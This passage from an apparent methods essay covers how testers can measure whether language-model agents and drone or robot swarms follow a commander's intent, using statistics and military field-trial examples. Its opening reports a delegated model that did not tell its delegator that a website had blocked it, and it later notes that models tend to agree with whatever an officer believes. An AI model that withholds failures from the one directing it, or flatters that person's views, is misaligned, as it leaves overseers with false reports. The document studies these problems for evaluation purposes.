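When a team fails, testers need to find where the purpose was lost. Whitworth and Hone (2007), in *Assessing the transmission of Commander's Intent*, proposed a tool for following intent down a chain of command. With machines, testers can compare the brigade's statement, the battalion's order, the orchestrator's plan and the message that reached the drone. They should also check the reports sent back up the chain. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), one language model delegated to another the task of looking up growth figures on the World Bank's website. The site blocked automated visitors,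 but the second model didn't report this, so the first kept sending requests that failed in the same way.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Three of Shattuck's company commanders matched their superior by coincidence. Software can also match a superior by coincidence, because it may act without using its instructions. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the text of an agent's task with "xxxx". GPT-5.6-Sol still took ordinary actions in 81% of its responses in a simulated household, 37% in a simulated science laboratory and 95% in a simulated online shop.

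Some runs of the crossing should replace the stated purposes with meaningless text of the same length. If the drones fly to the ford just as often, they aren't going because of the stated purpose. They may be relying on general knowledge about bridges, which is fine for the battalion in this crossing but doesn't show that the software can use a commander's intent.

The team's stated reason is further evidence. Arike and colleagues asked their simulated investors to state their goal at the end of each run. A language model then sorted the answers into the original goal, the competing goal, a mixture or neither, and the researchers checked some of the results by hand. Testers at the crossing could sort the team's reasons in a similar way, into the task, the battalion's purpose, the brigade's purpose, a mixture or anything else.

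But software can give a good reason that had no effect on what it did. A stronger check is to change the purpose and keep everything else the same. Suppose the brigade is instead sending the trucks over a repaired bridge to find out whether it can carry heavy loads. After the bridge collapses, the ford is of no use to the brigade. A team that flies to the ford under both purposes isn't acting on either.

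### Measuring shared intent

A match between the machine's action and the commander's covers only their first choice. Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007), in *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, asked people in a simulated law-enforcement task to rank several courses of action, and measured how well the rankings agreed. A common measure of this kind is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones:

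```
correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))
```

Here *n* is the number of actions. After the collapse, the rankings might be:

| Action | Commander | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send one drone to the ford and leave one at the bridge | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Send all five machines to the ford | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Wait for orders | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Keep filming the bridge | 4 | 4 | 2 |
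| **Correlation with the commander** | | **0.8** | **0.2** |

Shattuck's method would count machine 2 as a match and machine 1 as a mismatch. But if a fault stops machine 2 from dividing the drones, its next choice is to film the rubble.

Testers can also give the machine true and false statements about the commander's intent. Thomas, Pierce and colleagues (2007), in *Interpreting Commander's Intent*, did this with officers from Singapore and the United States during a simulated peace-enforcement operation. They scored the answers with signal detection theory, which separates knowledge from a tendency to agree:

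```
d′ = z(share of true statements accepted) − z(share of false statements accepted)
```

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A machine that accepts 95% of the true statements and 95% of the false ones has a d′ of 0, which means it can't tell them apart. One that accepts 90% of the true statements and 20% of the false ones has a d′ of about 2.1. Correcting for a machine's tendency to accept statements matters for language models, which may well agree with whatever an officer seems to believe.

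The choice of questions also affects the score. *CollabSim* (2026) questioned language-model agents working together. In three of four tasks, the agents' answers agreed more about the state of the task than about their partners' intentions. A test with questions only about what has happened to the bridge may therefore overstate how well the machines understand the battalion's intent.

In *How a machine can understand the command intent*, Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025) turned freely written intent into a measure of effectiveness that software can calculate. They also proposed a score for how well their tool had understood the intent. The tool's understanding pleasantly surprised platoon commanders. But a tool can explain an order well and still fail to act on it when, for example, a bridge collapses, so its actions need a separate score.

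Scores that improve after training also need careful interpretation. Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani studied 166 soldiers in 49 teams for *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (2014). Leaders spent 45 to 75 minutes discussing "what if" questions with their subordinates, whose answers then matched the leader's significantly better than before. But every team received the training, so some of the gain may have come from answering the questions twice. In some teams, the researchers had picked the leader at random that day, so almost any conversation might have helped. Similarly, if an engineer updates the drones' software and reruns the same situations, a better score may mean only that the update fixed those situations.

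### Lenient judges and commanders who disagree

Some of Shattuck's battalion commanders accepted decisions that differed substantially from their own, so the test needs at least two judges. Simply counting how often they agree is misleading. If each passes 80% of the answers, they will agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa removes this effect:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
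```

If these judges agree on 84% of the answers, kappa is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. *AgencyBench* (2026), a set of long tasks for AI agents, reports a kappa of 0.93 between human judges and a language-model judge. This is very high, but two judges can also agree because both are lenient. Testers can detect leniency by mixing in answers that the commander rejected in advance and counting how many the judges accept.

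The commander's record is also only one officer's opinion, so several battalion commanders should record their responses to the same situations without consulting one another. If they agree in 75% of cases, a machine that matches one of them 75% of the time is doing as well as a fellow commander would. Dropping the situations on which the commanders disagree may leave only the easy ones, so it is better to publish the score both with and without the disputed ones.

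### How many situations a test needs

Shattuck's figure of 53%, or 17 matches in 32 episodes, has a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 69%. On the strict count of 11 matches, the interval is about 20% to 52%. So the exercise can't show whether company commanders usually get their superior's intent right.

Both intervals are too narrow, because the calculation treats the 32 episodes as independent. They came from four battalions, with eight episodes in each, and a badly written intent statement could spoil all eight. Statisticians allow for this with a design effect:

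```
design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r
```

Here *m* is the number of episodes per battalion, and *r* is how alike those episodes are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If *r* is 0.2, the design effect is 2.4. The 32 episodes then carry as much information as about 13 independent ones, and the interval for 17 matches widens, running from about 29% to 76%.

The same problem can make a test of machines look much larger than it is. Simulating the collapse 500 times shows how reliably the software handles that collapse, but it shows hardly anything about how the software would handle the helicopter. A useful test needs many different situations across many different orders.

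Suppose one version of the software matches the commander 53% of the time and another 80%. The number of independent situations needed for each version is

```
n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²
```

where *p*₁ is 0.53, *p*₂ is 0.80 and *p* is their average. The result is 47. A test of that size has an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. With a design effect of 2.4, each version needs 113 situations. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 53% to 63%, takes about 380 independent situations for each version.

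Running both versions on the same situations is more efficient. *OntoPlan* (2026) compared a full robot planning system with cut-down versions on 150 matched tasks, using McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks where one version succeeded and the other failed. The full system succeeded on 13 tasks where the version without the scene-search tool failed, and failed on 10 where that version succeeded, a difference that could easily be chance. Compared with the version without the formal planner, the counts were 87 and 1.

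Suppose that at the crossing, only the better version succeeds in 32% of situations and only the worse version succeeds in 5%. Running both versions in each of about 40 independent situations would then be enough to detect the difference. Testing each version on a separate group of situations would take 94 situations in total.

### What the large field trials measured

The US defence research agency DARPA ran some of the largest field trials of one person directing many robots. Its OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) began in 2017 and held its final exercise in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes the goal as tactics that could implement a "swarm commander's intent". The achievements it lists are the number of vehicles, the use of virtual robots beside real ones, and new ways to control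 them, but it gives no measure of how well the robots served the intent.

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) concluded in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They used sensors and models to estimate the commander's workload, and found overload in only 3.2% of 12,181 estimates. The two commanders, who took turns, had both helped to develop the system, so less experienced operators might have found the job much harder.

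On the day visitors came, this team's objectives were to launch every working vehicle and keep activity high for the first 30 minutes. The team could have achieved both without learning anything useful about the town.

The robots followed plans that people had written in advance. One commander said he had no real way to amend the plan when new intelligence or threats appeared. The commanders generally responded to surprises by issuing new tactics themselves, so they had to work out what the mission now required.

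*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) reports the other team's results. One operator controlled 174 vehicles, while a separate commander decided what they should do. In one run with 100 vehicles, the swarm detected about 600 markers within 20 minutes. Some markers stood for high-value targets and others for building labels or harmless objects, so the total doesn't show whether the swarm found what it was sent to find. The team took part mainly in the reconnaissance phase, because its ground vehicles couldn't steer precisely enough to enter buildings.

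These results are good evidence that one person can keep more than 100 robots busy for hours. Neither team tested whether the robots would serve a higher purpose when their tasks failed. OFFSET could have tested this with fairly little effort by recording what the commander would want the robots to do if the main target moved, then moving it halfway through a run. Researchers are still studying the operator's side of the problem, as in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026).

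### A trial of the two-up purpose

Searches of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that gave some machines the purpose two levels up and others only the task, although one may exist. Several studies come close:

- *VagueBench* (2026) gives simulated household robots full and vague versions of the same instruction. Without the words "in the sink", for example, an agent told to wash a cabbage failed to use the sink. The vague versions leave out details of the task, not the reason for it.
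- *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) varies who divides the work among language-model defenders in a simulated game. Intruders got through in 32% of episodes against a team with a central commander, 29% against defenders acting independently, and 15% against defenders who settled their conflicts by auction. It doesn't vary what the defenders know about the purpose.
- *SearchSwarm* (2026) requires a main agent to tell each helper why its subtask matters to the overall question. This is a one-up purpose, but the same briefing also covers earlier findings, open questions and failed approaches. A gain from the whole briefing wouldn't show how much the reason contributed.
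- *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes testing agents on ambiguous instructions whose intended meaning the testers know. It doesn't yet have any results.

A direct trial would give the same machines five versions of the order:

| Version | What the machines receive |
|---|---|
| Task | "Watch the north bridge" |
| Better task | "Watch whichever crossing is usable until the last truck is over" |
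| One-up | The original task and the battalion's purpose |
| Two-up | The original task and both purposes |
| Filler | The original task and equally long text about the river, with no purpose |

The main comparison, between one-up and two-up, tests whether the second level helps. Comparing two-up with filler checks that the machines aren't just responding to a longer order. The better task is included because it may work as well as a stated purpose, which should be tested before armies build software to handle purposes. Its author must finish it before anyone writes the situations, or it will cover surprises nobody could have foreseen.

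The trial could use 20 missions with four surprises each, and an equal number of ordinary situations in which the team should carry on. Testers would run each situation several times with every version and average the results. In half the runs, they would cut the radio link just before the surprise, so that an orchestrator that knows the purpose can't correct a drone that doesn't. Lieutenants should go through the same situations with the same orders to provide a human score for comparison.

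Whether the second purpose is worth giving may well depend on the ordinary situations. Suppose the two-up version matches the commander in ten more of the 80 surprises but abandons a sound bridge in ten more of the 80 ordinary situations. On a normal afternoon the bridge is far more likely to stand than to fall, so the battalion would be better off with the one-up version.
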